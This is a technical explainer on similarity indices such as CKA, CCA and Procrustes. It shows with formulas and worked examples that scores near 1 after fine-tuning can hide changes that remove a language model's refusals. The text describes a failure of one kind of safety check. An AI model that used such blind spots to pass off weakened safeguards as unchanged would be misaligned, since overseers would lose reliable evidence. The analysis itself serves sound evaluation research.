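# When representation similarity scores miss fine-tuning changes that decide behaviour

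## What similarity indices compare before and after fine-tuning

A similarity index is a single number that summarises how alike the internal activity of two neural networks is on the same set of examples. It usually runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical up to certain permitted transformations. The best-known indices are centered kernel alignment (CKA) and a family of methods derived from canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical technique for relating two sets of measurements. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, counts CKA among the most widely used measures for comparing neural representations, and *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) describes it as a standard tool for analysing how training changes language models.

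Researchers often apply these indices to a model before and after fine-tuning, and take a score near one as evidence that the training changed the model little. That inference matters most when it concerns a safety behaviour, such as a language model's refusal to help with dangerous requests.

### Activations, fine-tuning and refusals

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, combines them using learned weights, and passes on a new list. The numbers a layer outputs for a given input are its activations, one per unit. Running *n* inputs through the network and recording one layer's activations gives an activation matrix, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. In language models, a layer often has several thousand units. These models also produce separate activations for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the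 researcher has to reduce them to one row per prompt. Common choices are to use the last token's activations or to average over all tokens.

An index can only reflect how a model responds to the comparison inputs, which are the inputs that fill the rows. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) explicitly defined a unit's representation as its responses to a finite dataset, because listing its response to every possible input would be impractical.

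Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. Low-rank fine-tuning keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains only a correction BA, the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 correction to it has 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. Both methods produce a model with the same layers and units as the original.

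Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. To measure refusal, an evaluator sends the model a fixed list of harmful requests and sorts the answers. The evaluator can search for stock phrases of apology or have a judge, usually a second language model, grade each answer, which takes more resources. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The harmfulness rate, or attack success rate, is the share that the judge grades as fulfilled. The two need not add up to 100%, because a model can also give a useless or incoherent answer without refusing. Refusal can depend on very few of the directions in a model's activation space.

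These rates describe a model's outputs, whereas similarity indices compare the internal representations that lead to those outputs. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) call the two kinds of comparison functional and representational, and warn that we cannot generally expect them to correlate.

### How the indices turn activations into a score

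Let X be a layer's activation matrix before fine-tuning and Y its activation matrix afterwards, both computed on the same *n* comparison inputs. For a matrix M, let ‖M‖ be the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) and ‖M‖∗ the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values).

The usual first step is centring, which subtracts each column's average from that column, so that an activation records how far an input departs from the typical input. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) showed why this matters before anyone applied the method to neural networks. The paper used a toy problem in which all points of one class sit at one spot and all points of the other class sit at another, and measured how well a table of similarities between the points matched a table built from the class labels. The classes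 separate perfectly, so the match should be 1. With centring it was 1 for every class balance, but without centring it was about 0.71 when the classes were of equal size, because a constant in the similarities distorted the comparison. On one real dataset, the match's correlation with the resulting classifier's performance was 0.95 with centring and −0.45 without it.

The table of similarities is the Gram matrix, XXᵀ. It is *n* × *n*, and each entry is the dot product of the layer's activations for two inputs, which is large when the layer responds to both in a similar way. Because the rows and columns correspond to inputs rather than units, networks with different numbers of units produce Gram matrices of the same size.

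Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices, with each matrix treated as one long list of numbers:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Two layers are considered alike if inputs that resemble each other in one also resemble each other in the other. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduces the index using an identity that removes the Gram matrices from the formula. Multiplying the two Gram matrices entry by entry and summing the results gives the same total as squaring and summing the dot products between every column of X and every column of Y. The denominator rescales that total so that a matrix compared with itself scores 1. Statisticians knew the linear version long before under other names, including the RV coefficient of 1976.

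CCA starts from the columns instead. It looks for a weighted sum of the units in X and a weighted sum of the units in Y that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then looks for the next such pair, under the condition that each new sum is uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same layer, and so on. The correlations are ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on down to ρₚ, where *p* is the smaller number of units, and the simplest summary is their average:

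mean CCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

Here two layers are alike if each pattern in one has a matching pattern in the other, however faint the pattern is.

Raghu and colleagues judged that many of the faint patterns in a trained network are noise. Their variant, SVCCA, first finds the principal directions of each matrix, the directions in activation space ranked by how much the activations vary along them. It keeps only as many as account for a set share of the variance, normally 99%, and applies CCA to what remains:

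SVCCA(X, Y) = mean CCA(X′, Y′), where X′ and Y′ are X and Y without their low-variance directions

In other words, two layers are alike if their main patterns match. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, kept all the correlations but replaced the plain average with a weighted one. In their variant, PWCCA, the weight of a correlation depends on how much of the original activations its pattern accounts for:

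PWCCA(X, Y) = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ is the *i*-th pattern found in X and xⱼ is the *j*-th column of X. A mismatch in a pattern lowers the score in proportion to how prominent that pattern is in X. The weights come from X alone, so swapping the two models can change the score.

Procrustes similarity is the most geometric of the group. It treats the rows of X and Y as two clouds of points, rotates or reflects one cloud until it lies as close to the other as possible, and measures the remaining agreement:

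Procrustes(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

Many papers instead report the leftover distance between the clouds, where 0 means a perfect match. Klabunde and colleagues list several versions of this distance, and the plain one includes neither centring nor rescaling.

The same score on different similarity indices can reflect different amounts of change. For example, if a layer has a single unit whose activations before and after fine-tuning have a correlation of 0.9, mean CCA and Procrustes similarity both equal 0.9, but linear CKA equals 0.81, the square of the correlation.

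### What leaves each score unchanged

Every index is invariant to some transformations, so it cannot distinguish two representations that differ only by one of them. Klabunde and colleagues treat choosing these transformations as the central decision in designing a measure. The table shows four transformations for the centred indices, as classified by Kornblith and colleagues and Klabunde and colleagues. A constant shift adds the same vector to every input's activations. Uniform scaling multiplies all activations by one positive number. An invertible linear map can stretch, shear and mix the units in any way that another linear map can undo.

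| Index | Constant shift | Uniform scaling | Rotation or reflection | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | no effect | no effect | no effect | changes the score |
| Mean CCA | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| SVCCA | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect only if the same subspace survives the truncation |
| PWCCA | no effect | no effect | can change the score | can change the score |
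| Procrustes similarity | no effect | no effect | no effect | changes the score |

PWCCA is not invariant in the strict sense, because rotating X changes the weights αᵢ. But if Y is an invertible linear map of X, every correlation ρᵢ equals 1, so their weighted average is also 1. A fine-tuned layer that differed from its parent only by such a map would therefore get a perfect PWCCA score.

The column for constant shifts follows from centring. If fine-tuning only added one fixed vector to a layer's activations on all the comparison inputs, centring would remove that vector and every index in the table would equal exactly 1.

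### Why the indices were built this way

Raghu et al. and Morcos et al. wanted to compare networks that had started from different random weights. The tenth unit of one such network need not correspond to the tenth unit of another, so comparing them unit by unit can miss what the networks have in common. Raghu et al. trained two small networks on the same toy regression task. The networks' most active units looked nothing alike when plotted, but after SVCCA aligned the two layers, their leading directions were almost identical.

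Another argument was that a similarity index should ignore any invertible linear transformation of the activations, not just rotations. Suppose a layer's activations X feed into a next layer with weights W. If someone replaces X with XA, for an invertible matrix A, and W with A⁻¹W, the product is still XW and the network's output does not change. An index that scored X and XA as different would be measuring something with no effect on behaviour.

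Kornblith and colleagues accepted the algebra but disagreed with the conclusion. They proved that an index with this full invariance gives the same result for any two full-rank representations once the layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. This is a serious problem for language models, because with 150 prompts and a layer of several thousand units, CCA can almost always find perfect matches, whatever the two models have learned. Kornblith and colleagues also pointed out that training by gradient descent is sensitive to stretching but not to rotation, and that networks from different starting points develop similar large principal directions. They concluded that an index should disregard only rotations and uniform scaling.

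They tested the resulting index with a matching task. They trained ten image classifiers of the same design from different random weights, then used each index to find, for every layer of one network, the most similar layer in another. The correct match was the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA identified it 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, 15.1% for the better version of SVCCA and 11.1% for PWCCA. The gap was much smaller for Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, where all the indices did reasonably well.

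This result explains much of CKA's later popularity, but the matching task rewards an index for ignoring differences. Two separately trained networks differ in many details, and an index passes the test if those details do not hide the shared structure of a layer. The task was not designed to test whether the same index would detect a small but consequential difference between two nearly identical networks.

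### Comparing a model with its own descendant

The early work did include comparisons within a single network. Raghu and colleagues compared layers during training with their final state and found that the layers nearest the input settled first. They then stopped training those layers early, which saved computation and appeared to improve accuracy on new images. This may be the earliest practical use of a high similarity score as a sign that a layer has finished changing, and the accuracy of the finished network provided a direct check. Morcos and colleagues found that many canonical correlations kept changing long after a network's performance had levelled off, and interpreted the part still changing as noise that the network did not need. They measured performance as average success on image classification or text prediction, so a pattern that affects only a rare kind of input could look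 like noise.

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) repeats the rationale for the invariances, that the units of different networks have no natural correspondence, and then defines CKA for two networks or for one network with different parameters. But a model and its fine-tuned version do have a natural correspondence. The tenth unit after fine-tuning developed from the tenth unit before, with the same connections and, after a short training run, nearly the same weights, so one can subtract X from Y directly. Klabunde and colleagues note that treating rotated representations as equivalent makes no sense when the axes already have fixed meanings, such as in a classifier's output. A measure that ignores column order would score two classifiers as equivalent even if they assigned full probability to different classes. Completely swapping a classifier's "refuse" and "comply" outputs, for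 example, would score 1.

The argument that later layers can compensate for a rotation A of the activations X holds if the next layer's weights change from W to A⁻¹W. Two networks trained separately have each fitted their later layers to their own earlier ones, so a rotation between them is harmless. In a fine-tuned model, however, the later layers start out fitted to the parent's activations. If fine-tuning rotates an earlier layer's activations but leaves the later weights unchanged, the next layer computes XAW instead of XW, and the output can change even though the similarity index does not.

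Before the first step of fine-tuning, X and Y are the same matrix, so every index equals 1. High scores are therefore expected after almost any light fine-tuning, whereas a high score between separately trained networks is a finding in itself. When comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, the interesting information is in small departures from 1.

### One name, several numbers

Small departures from perfect similarity are hard to interpret if the score depends on the software. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, examined the code behind five papers that used CKA and needed twelve names for the versions they found. The versions differed in the kernel, the rule for computing similarity between two inputs, which can be the dot product or a function of distance. They also differed in the estimator, since the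 standard formula has a bias that shrinks only in proportion to the number of inputs, and later authors proposed corrected ones. Finally, some code returns the result as a cosine and some as an angle. A cosine of 0.99 looks closer to identity than the equivalent angle of about 8 degrees.

Cloos and colleagues generated random data with 40 examples and 20 features, added increasing amounts of noise, and compared each noisy copy with the original using every version of CKA. The scores for the same pair varied widely, and no simple conversion turned one version into another. Kornblith and colleagues had found that linear and distance-based kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, but one setting of the distance-based kernel lowered the matching accuracy from 99.3% to 80.6%. A reported "CKA of 0.98" is therefore incomplete without the kernel, the estimator and the number of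 comparison inputs.

### How researchers read a high score

Researchers now usually plot one CKA value per layer and read high values as a sign that fine-tuning did not change those layers. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) is a careful example. It reports linear CKA at each layer of a language model over 150 prompts, concludes that fine-tuning preserved the structure of the early layers, and finds the largest divergence at the third layer from the end. The curve hardly changed when the prompts were paraphrased or when fine-tuning started from other random seeds, with correlations of 0.99 in both cases. These checks show that the curve is repeatable, but they don't test whether CKA is sensitive to the change that altered the model's behaviour, and the paper itself describes its evidence as correlational. Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2025), in *SliceFine*,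 likewise interpret higher CKA as staying closer to the original model.

Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, fully fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on 10.1 million English-Hindi sentence pairs. They found the early layers almost perfectly aligned with those of the original model and took this to mean that the model still encoded text in the same way. After training, its English-to-Hindi score on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, had risen from 5.93 to 29.23. They traced the change to the upper layers, so a near-perfect similarity score at one depth can accompany a very large change in what the model can do.

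Even an accurate measure of where activations changed may not show which parts of a model matter for behaviour. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four language models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They identified the components that drove performance on each task by estimating how much corrupting each component's input would harm the output. The layers with the most such components were generally not the layers that had changed most. The researchers measured change mainly through attention patterns and the answers they could decode from each layer, so the result is not a test of CKA, though they too treat a layer with a CKA of 1 as unchanged by fine-tuning.

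Klabunde and colleagues reason that if two models behave very differently on some inputs, their activations on those inputs must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone explains the difference. Some measure should detect the difference in activations, but a particular index on a particular set of prompts may not change enough for a researcher to notice. A developer who fine-tunes a model, finds a CKA of 0.99 at every layer and skips the refusal test is assuming that CKA would have dropped noticeably if refusals had changed. The question is whether a score near one ever justifies skipping the test.

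## Why a score near one leaves room for a decisive change

A similarity index condenses all the variation in a layer's activations into one number, and for most indices the strongest patterns of variation contribute most to it. A decision such as refusing a request can depend on a single weak pattern. The formulas for the indices show how much such a pattern can change while the score stays near one.

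### Deleting one direction

Suppose that a layer's centred activations vary along *d* principal directions, with variances v₁, v₂ and so on. For each direction *i*, list the positions of all *n* comparison inputs along it and rescale the list to length 1. Call this list uᵢ. The lists for different principal directions are uncorrelated, so the Gram matrix splits into one term per direction:

XXᵀ = n (v₁u₁u₁ᵀ + v₂u₂u₂ᵀ + …)

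Now let Y be the same activations with direction *k* deleted, so that every input sits at the same point along it. YYᵀ then lacks the *k*-th term and otherwise equals XXᵀ. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices. Leaving out the factor *n*, which cancels, their dot product is the sum of vᵢ² over the surviving directions. The length of XXᵀ is the square root of the sum of vᵢ² over all directions, and the length of YYᵀ is the square root of the sum over the survivors. Dividing gives

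CKA = √(1 − vₖ² / Σᵢ vᵢ²)

Procrustes similarity uses the singular values of XᵀY, which are vᵢ for each surviving direction and 0 for the deleted one. The same steps lead to a formula without the squares:

Procrustes = √(1 − vₖ / Σᵢ vᵢ)

CCA matches every remaining direction perfectly and the deleted one not at all, so mean CCA is (d − 1)/d, regardless of the deleted direction's variance. PWCCA depends on how the units lie relative to the principal directions. In the simplest case, where each unit lies along one principal direction, direction *i* has weight √vᵢ, and deleting direction *k* gives a score of 1 − √vₖ / Σᵢ √vᵢ.

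For example, a layer might have five directions with variances 100, 10, 5, 2 and 1. Half of the comparison inputs are harmful prompts, at +1 along the fifth direction, and half are harmless prompts, at −1. The readout (the later part of the network, which turns these activations into a decision) refuses any prompt above 0.5 along the fifth direction. Deleting that direction moves every prompt to 0 along it, so the model refuses none of them. The table shows the resulting scores, along with those for deleting the first direction instead.

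| Index | Score after deleting direction *k* | Without the fifth direction | Without the first direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | √(1 − vₖ² / Σᵢ vᵢ²) | 0.99995 | 0.113 |
| Procrustes similarity | √(1 − vₖ / Σᵢ vᵢ) | 0.996 | 0.391 |
| PWCCA | 1 − √vₖ / Σᵢ √vᵢ | 0.944 | 0.439 |
| Mean CCA | (d − 1) / d | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| SVCCA at 99% of variance | depends on the truncation | 1 | 0.75 |

CKA barely changes because the refusal direction contributes only 1 to the sum of squared variances, which is 10,130. Deleting a single direction would bring CKA below 0.99 only if its variance were at least 14.2, and only the first direction has that much. Deleting all four weaker directions would remove four fifths of the layer's dimensions but still leave CKA at 0.994 and Procrustes similarity at 0.921.

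SVCCA gives a perfect score for a different reason. To remove noise, it first truncates the activations to the directions that explain 99% of the variance. The first four directions account for 117/118 of the variance, or 99.2%, so this step discards the refusal direction, the only evidence of the change, from the original activations before the comparison.

Mean CCA appears to be the most sensitive index here only because the example has so few dimensions. In a layer with 4,096 directions, deleting one gives a mean CCA of 4,095/4,096, or 0.9998. Some software averages only over the directions that Y still has, which would return 1. The PWCCA value of 0.944 is for patterns along the principal directions. Four of the correlations are tied at 1, and the definition of PWCCA does not determine which four patterns represent them. Other equally valid choices raise the value to as much as 0.971.

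### How much weight faint directions receive

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived closely related formulas and tested them on electrode recordings from monkeys. Instead of deleting a principal direction, they replaced the positions along it with random noise of the same variance. The noise adds nothing to the overlap between the two datasets but still counts towards the size of both, so the square roots disappear:

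CKA ≈ 1 − vₖ² / Σᵢ vᵢ²

Procrustes ≈ 1 − vₖ / Σᵢ vᵢ

CKA therefore falls with the square of the direction's variance, and Procrustes similarity falls in proportion to the variance. Cloos and colleagues found that measured scores followed these curves closely in all five datasets they tried. For the fifth direction in the example above, the formulas give 0.9999 and 0.992. Cloos and colleagues also examined a version of Procrustes that converts the cosine to an angle and rescales the angle to run from 0 to 1. That version would give 0.917, because the angle changes steeply when the cosine is near 1.

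Their main experiment tested what a high score guarantees. They started with random numbers in the same format as a set of recordings from monkeys and gradually adjusted them to raise one similarity score. During this process, they trained classifiers to read the monkeys' task from the artificial data. When they optimised CKA, the artificial data reproduced the strongest principal direction first and the faint ones only at scores close to 1. With the angular Procrustes score, the faint directions appeared much earlier. In one task, recorded from a region involved in eye movements, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Data optimised for CKA reached scores near 1, but a classifier still identified the relevant feature less well than it could from the real recordings.

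Cloos and colleagues found no general threshold for a good score. On a single dataset, the score at which the artificial data carried most of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the similarity index. An angular Procrustes score of 0.5 was enough for one dataset, while another needed more than 0.8. These thresholds don't apply to fine-tuning, because the artificial datasets began as noise and moved towards the target, whereas a fine-tuned model begins as an exact copy of the original and moves away from it. The formulas still apply because they depend only on the variances. Cloos and colleagues also cite earlier work in which Ding and others deleted principal directions from trained networks and found that CKA was sensitive mainly to the top ones.

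Emphasising variance can also cause the opposite error, in which CKA falls because of a large pattern that no later computation uses. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding strong but irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations can lower their CKA. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that pairs of networks can compute the same function while their linear CKA tends to zero.

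### Changes that leave the score at exactly one

Shrinking a direction can change behaviour as much as deleting it. Suppose fine-tuning multiplies every position along the refusal direction by 0.1. Harmful prompts move from +1 to 0.1, which is below the threshold of 0.5, and the model stops refusing. Multiplying by any nonzero factor is an invertible linear map, so mean CCA and PWCCA are both exactly 1. Mean CCA drops to 0.8 only when the factor is zero, although the readout receives practically the same signal with a factor of one in a million. CKA does respond to the shrinking, but with a factor of 0.1 it is 0.99995, the same to five decimal places as after deletion.

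A factor of −1 is worse because it swaps the two groups, making the model refuse the harmless prompts and answer the harmful ones. All five indices are exactly 1 because this change is a reflection.

Centring also removes any constant vector **c** added to every input's activations, so every centred index stays at exactly 1, however long **c** is. But the output of a readout with fixed weights **w** shifts by the dot product of **w** and **c** on every input. In the example, lowering all positions along the refusal direction by 0.6 moves the harmful prompts from 1 to 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5, and ends all refusals. Raising the threshold to 1.1 would have the same effect.

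*Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025) notes that uncentred kernel alignment does react to constant shifts in activations. Removing the average activation is sensible when comparing separately trained networks, because there it is an arbitrary offset. In a fine-tuned model, however, the later layers learned their thresholds relative to the parent's average activation, so a shift in that average is a real change in their input. Nearly constant shifts also occur in real models after narrow fine-tuning (further training on data from one small domain or for one specific behaviour).

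Replacing the dot product in CKA with another kernel does not solve this. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) states that linear CKA compares global geometry, whereas a Gaussian kernel with a small bandwidth emphasises local structure. But the Gaussian kernel depends only on the distances between inputs, and a constant shift or a reflection leaves those distances unchanged.

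### A small change can flip a decision

The examples so far alter one direction in a specific way. We can also put a lower limit on CKA for any change that is small compared with the strongest direction. Let X be the centred activations and let Y = X + E, where E is also centred and has Frobenius norm |E|. Let *s* be the largest singular value of X, so that *s*² is *n* times the variance of the first principal direction.

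The new Gram matrix is XXᵀ plus three extra terms:

YYᵀ − XXᵀ = XEᵀ + EXᵀ + EEᵀ

Each of the first two terms has a norm of at most s|E|, and the third has a norm of at most |E|². The norm of XXᵀ is at least s². Relative to the original Gram matrix, then, the change is no larger than

h = 2|E|/s + (|E|/s)²

Picture XXᵀ as an arrow, with the tip of YYᵀ somewhere inside a ball around the tip of XXᵀ whose radius is *h* times the arrow's length. If *h* is below 1, the largest possible angle between the two arrows occurs when YYᵀ just touches the ball's edge, and the sine of that angle is *h*. CKA is the cosine, so

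CKA ≥ √(1 − h²)

When |E|/s = 0.05, *h* is 0.1025 and CKA is at least 0.9947, regardless of how the change affects the model's behaviour.

Usama and Chang (2026) prove a similar bound in *The System Prompt Illusion*. The terms proportional to |E| cancel between the numerator and denominator of CKA, leaving a loss of at most about 2|E|²/‖XᵀX‖. This bound agrees with the one above to leading order when a single direction dominates the variance. *AttnDiff* (2026) includes a similar guarantee that CKA stays close to 1 when the two centred Gram matrices are close.

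A fixed readout has no such protection. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, gives the exact relation for a language model whose final output weights stay frozen. The model chooses between two tokens by comparing their scores, and the margin is the difference between the scores. Let **a** be the difference between the two tokens' output weights and **e** the change in the final activations for a given input. Then

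new margin = old margin + **a** · **e**

The decision flips once the change along **a** cancels the old margin, so even a small change in that direction can be decisive. Changes at right angles to **a** have no effect on this choice, however large they are. Wu reports CKA only as a secondary statistic because CKA ignores transformations that change what a frozen output layer computes.

The margin changes in proportion to **e**, while the loss in CKA is at most roughly proportional to its square. If a change is ten times smaller, its effect on the margin is ten times smaller, but the largest possible loss in CKA is about a hundred times smaller. A small change can therefore move the margin noticeably while leaving CKA practically indistinguishable from 1.

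In the five-direction example, suppose fine-tuning moves only the harmful prompts, from 1 to 0.4 along the refusal direction, and all refusals disappear. After centring, each prompt has moved by 0.3, while the standard deviation along the first direction is 10, so |E|/s is 0.03. The bound guarantees a CKA of at least 0.998. The actual value is 0.99999, because the change lies entirely in the direction with the least variance, and Procrustes similarity is 0.9996. Mean CCA, PWCCA and SVCCA are exactly 1, because the change amounts to shrinking the refusal direction to 0.7 of its size and shifting all the prompts down by 0.3.

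Wu's relation also shows that dividing an input's margin by the length of **a** gives the distance from the input's activations to the nearest point where the two tokens tie. If the activations move by less than the smallest such distance over all competing tokens, the model's choice of token cannot change. That distance depends on the readout's weights, which do not appear in the formula for any similarity index.

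Usama and Chang compared the activations of 17 chat models with and without various system prompts, which are instructions placed before the user's message. They counted a layer as modified if its CKA fell below 0.95. In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a persona modified 50.3% of layers on average. Safety instructions modified 7.3%, which was not significantly different from the 4.9% for minimal instructions. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, could identify the type of system prompt at every layer. Usama and Chang conclude that the models register safety instructions without acting on them deeply. Under their own bound, the instructions could instead act along directions with too little variance to affect CKA.

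CKA appears to track some behavioural changes. Across the 17 models, the share of modified layers had a rank correlation of 0.761 with the size of the prompts' effect on the models' answers. But Usama and Chang measured this effect by how much the wording of the answers overlapped. A persona changes the wording of almost every answer, whereas a change in refusals might affect only a few.

*AttnDiff* relies on the stability of CKA to recognise unauthorised copies of a model, even after someone has fine-tuned, pruned or merged them. It applies CKA to summaries of the model's attention patterns, and in one test ordinary fine-tuning left the score at about 0.998. Identifying a model's descendants works best if the score stays high when behaviour changes, but a safety check needs a score that responds to those changes.

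### An average over many readouts

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) showed that linear CKA measures how well readouts from two networks agree on average over a range of possible tasks.

The argument starts with a target **z**, a list containing one desired output for each comparison input. Each network has a linear readout that best matches this target, given a penalty on large weights. The best weights for X are proportional to Xᵀ**z**, so the readout's outputs are proportional to XXᵀ**z** for X and, likewise, to YYᵀ**z** for Y. The dot product of the two lists of outputs measures how much the networks agree on this target. If **z** is random, with uncorrelated entries of equal variance, the average of that dot product is proportional to the dot product of the two Gram matrices. Rescaling it so that a network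 scores 1 against itself gives linear CKA. Penalizing the size of the readout's outputs instead of its weights gives the average squared canonical correlation.

One readout can fail unnoticed because the average weights a target that follows principal direction *i* by vᵢ². In the five-direction example, the target that matches the first direction has 98.7% of the total weight, and the one that matches the refusal direction has about 0.01%. Deleting the refusal direction reduces agreement on its target to zero, but CKA is still 0.99995 because agreement on the other targets is perfect. Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the best and worst cases over all targets, and suggest that researchers with a specific hypothesis could compare networks on one fixed target. Refusal would be a natural choice for a safety check.

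A second limitation is that the calculation fits a new readout to each network, so even perfect agreement means only that the same information is available in both. The fine-tuned model's later layers, however, may still process the activations with their old weights. When fine-tuning lowers the value for harmful prompts from 1 to 0.4, the two groups remain perfectly separable, and a new readout with a threshold of −0.3 would restore every refusal. But the model's own readout still has a threshold of 0.5, so the model refuses nothing.

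Harvey and colleagues then show that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between the readouts' outputs. The reverse holds only if the difference between the two Gram matrices is confined to a few dimensions. This fits the finding by Cloos and colleagues that, on one of their datasets, a high angular Procrustes score implied a high CKA score, but not the reverse.

Linear CKA can be close to 1 while Procrustes similarity is much lower. For example, if a layer has one direction of variance 100 and 4,095 directions of variance 0.1, deleting all of the weak directions gives a CKA of 0.998 and a Procrustes similarity of 0.443. *Contravariance Theory* argues that high linear CKA implies high similarity under a scaled version of Procrustes. This can be consistent with the example, because Procrustes similarity must approach 1 as CKA does if the number of dimensions is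 fixed. With thousands of dimensions, though, CKA may have to be extremely close to 1 before Procrustes similarity is also close to 1.

Procrustes similarity is therefore the stricter of the two scores, particularly when many faint directions change together. If only one changes, it is also close to 1 (0.996 in the five-direction example).

### Dilution by harmless inputs

The variance of a direction depends on the comparison inputs, so the choice of prompts can make a refusal direction prominent or nearly invisible. Suppose that a share *p* of the prompts is harmful and that the average harmful prompt lies a distance D from the average harmless one. The overall average then lies at a distance of (1 − p)D from the harmful group and pD from the harmless group. Weighting the squared distances by the size of each group gives the variance that the separation contributes:

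p(1 − p)²D² + (1 − p)p²D² = p(1 − p)D²

The variance due to the separation between harmful and harmless prompts is largest when the two groups are equal in size. It is then D²/4, where D is the distance between the group means. With 1% harmful prompts it is 0.0099D², about 25 times smaller. CKA sums squared variances, so the separation's contribution to that sum is about 640 times smaller.

The next table uses the four main directions from the earlier example, with variances of 100, 10, 5 and 2, and adds a much more prominent refusal direction. The two groups are 10 units apart along this direction, and all members of a group have the same position on it. In every row, fine-tuning deletes the refusal direction completely.

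| Share of harmful prompts | Variance from the separation | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 0.971 | 0.908 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.996 | 0.964 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.99995 | 0.996 |
| 0.1% | 0.0999 | 0.9999995 | 0.9996 |

The model has lost the same behaviour in each case. Harmful requests are rare in general text, so a researcher who compares activations on such text would get a score like those near the bottom of the table.

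Using only harmful prompts does not solve the problem either. The formula gives zero when *p* is 0 or 1, because a single group has no separation to measure. If fine-tuning moves the representations of all harmful prompts by the same amount towards those of the harmless ones, centring removes this shift when the score is computed on harmful prompts alone.

Restricting the inputs does help if fine-tuning rearranges the affected inputs relative to each other. Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, studied unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge. They fine-tuned an image classifier to forget one of its ten classes. Its accuracy fell from 95.0% to 0.4% on that class and from 94.5% to 92.9% on the others. Linear CKA between the original and fine-tuned models was 0.23 on images of the forgotten class and 0.95 on images of the other classes.

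Wu found a related pattern in language models, but measured the size of activation changes instead of a similarity index. Wu taught a model seven tasks in sequence and compared several ways of storing the new knowledge. Training one low-rank adapter throughout changed the activations on general mathematics and code inputs by 97% and 39% of their original size. Updating only a separate memory table changed them by 26% and 15%. The model forgot as much of the earlier tasks with the memory table as with the adapter, although the memory table looked much safer on the general inputs. Forgetting tracked the changes on each task's own inputs, with a rank correlation of 0.85 in this model and 0.71 in a second one, and not the changes on general inputs.

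### Changes after the measured layer

A layer's activations depend only on the input and on the weights up to that layer. If fine-tuning changes only later weights, X and Y are identical and every index equals 1 for any prompts.

In Le and colleagues' simplest unlearning method, the classifier consists of an encoder, which turns an image into a list of features, and a final layer, which assigns the class. The method leaves the encoder unchanged and inserts one fixed operation after it, which removes the component of the features that points towards the forgotten class. Accuracy on that class fell from 95.0% to 0, while accuracy on the other classes rose from 94.5% to 95.0%. Le and colleagues did not report CKA scores for the encoder because it had not changed. An attack that uses the encoder's features to infer whether an image was in the training data had a success rate of 56.7% both before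 and after unlearning. The encoder had kept its information about the class, but the model no longer used it.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) analysed two-layer linear networks, which are simple enough to solve exactly. These networks multiply the input by one weight matrix and then by another. If two of them share the first matrix but not the second, their hidden activations are the same but their outputs differ. Braun and colleagues conclude that two networks can have similar representations without having similar functions, and vice versa. They also found that networks that tolerate random noise in their weights have much less freedom and must use task-specific representations. Activations may be more informative about function in these networks, but a change in a later layer would still not affect an earlier layer's score.

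Measuring similarity at every layer reveals most of the weight changes that measuring a single layer would miss, since a change in one layer's weights usually alters the next layer's activations. It still misses changes to the final output weights, because no layer follows them. Many low-rank fine-tuning runs leave those weights frozen, so any change in the model's outputs must come from a change in the last layer's activations. That change can still lie along a direction with so little variance that the last layer's CKA rounds to 1.

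## Controlled tests of the indices

The deletion formula predicts how a score responds to one idealised change. Researchers test the indices more generally by altering activations, measuring the loss of function and comparing it with the change in the score. An index can fail by staying high after function has changed or by dropping when function has not.

### Deleting the weakest directions

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) introduced this approach and took its two criteria from statistics. An index should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and not to changes that don't (specificity). Most of the paper's tests used BERT, a Transformer for text whose base version has 12 layers of 768 units.

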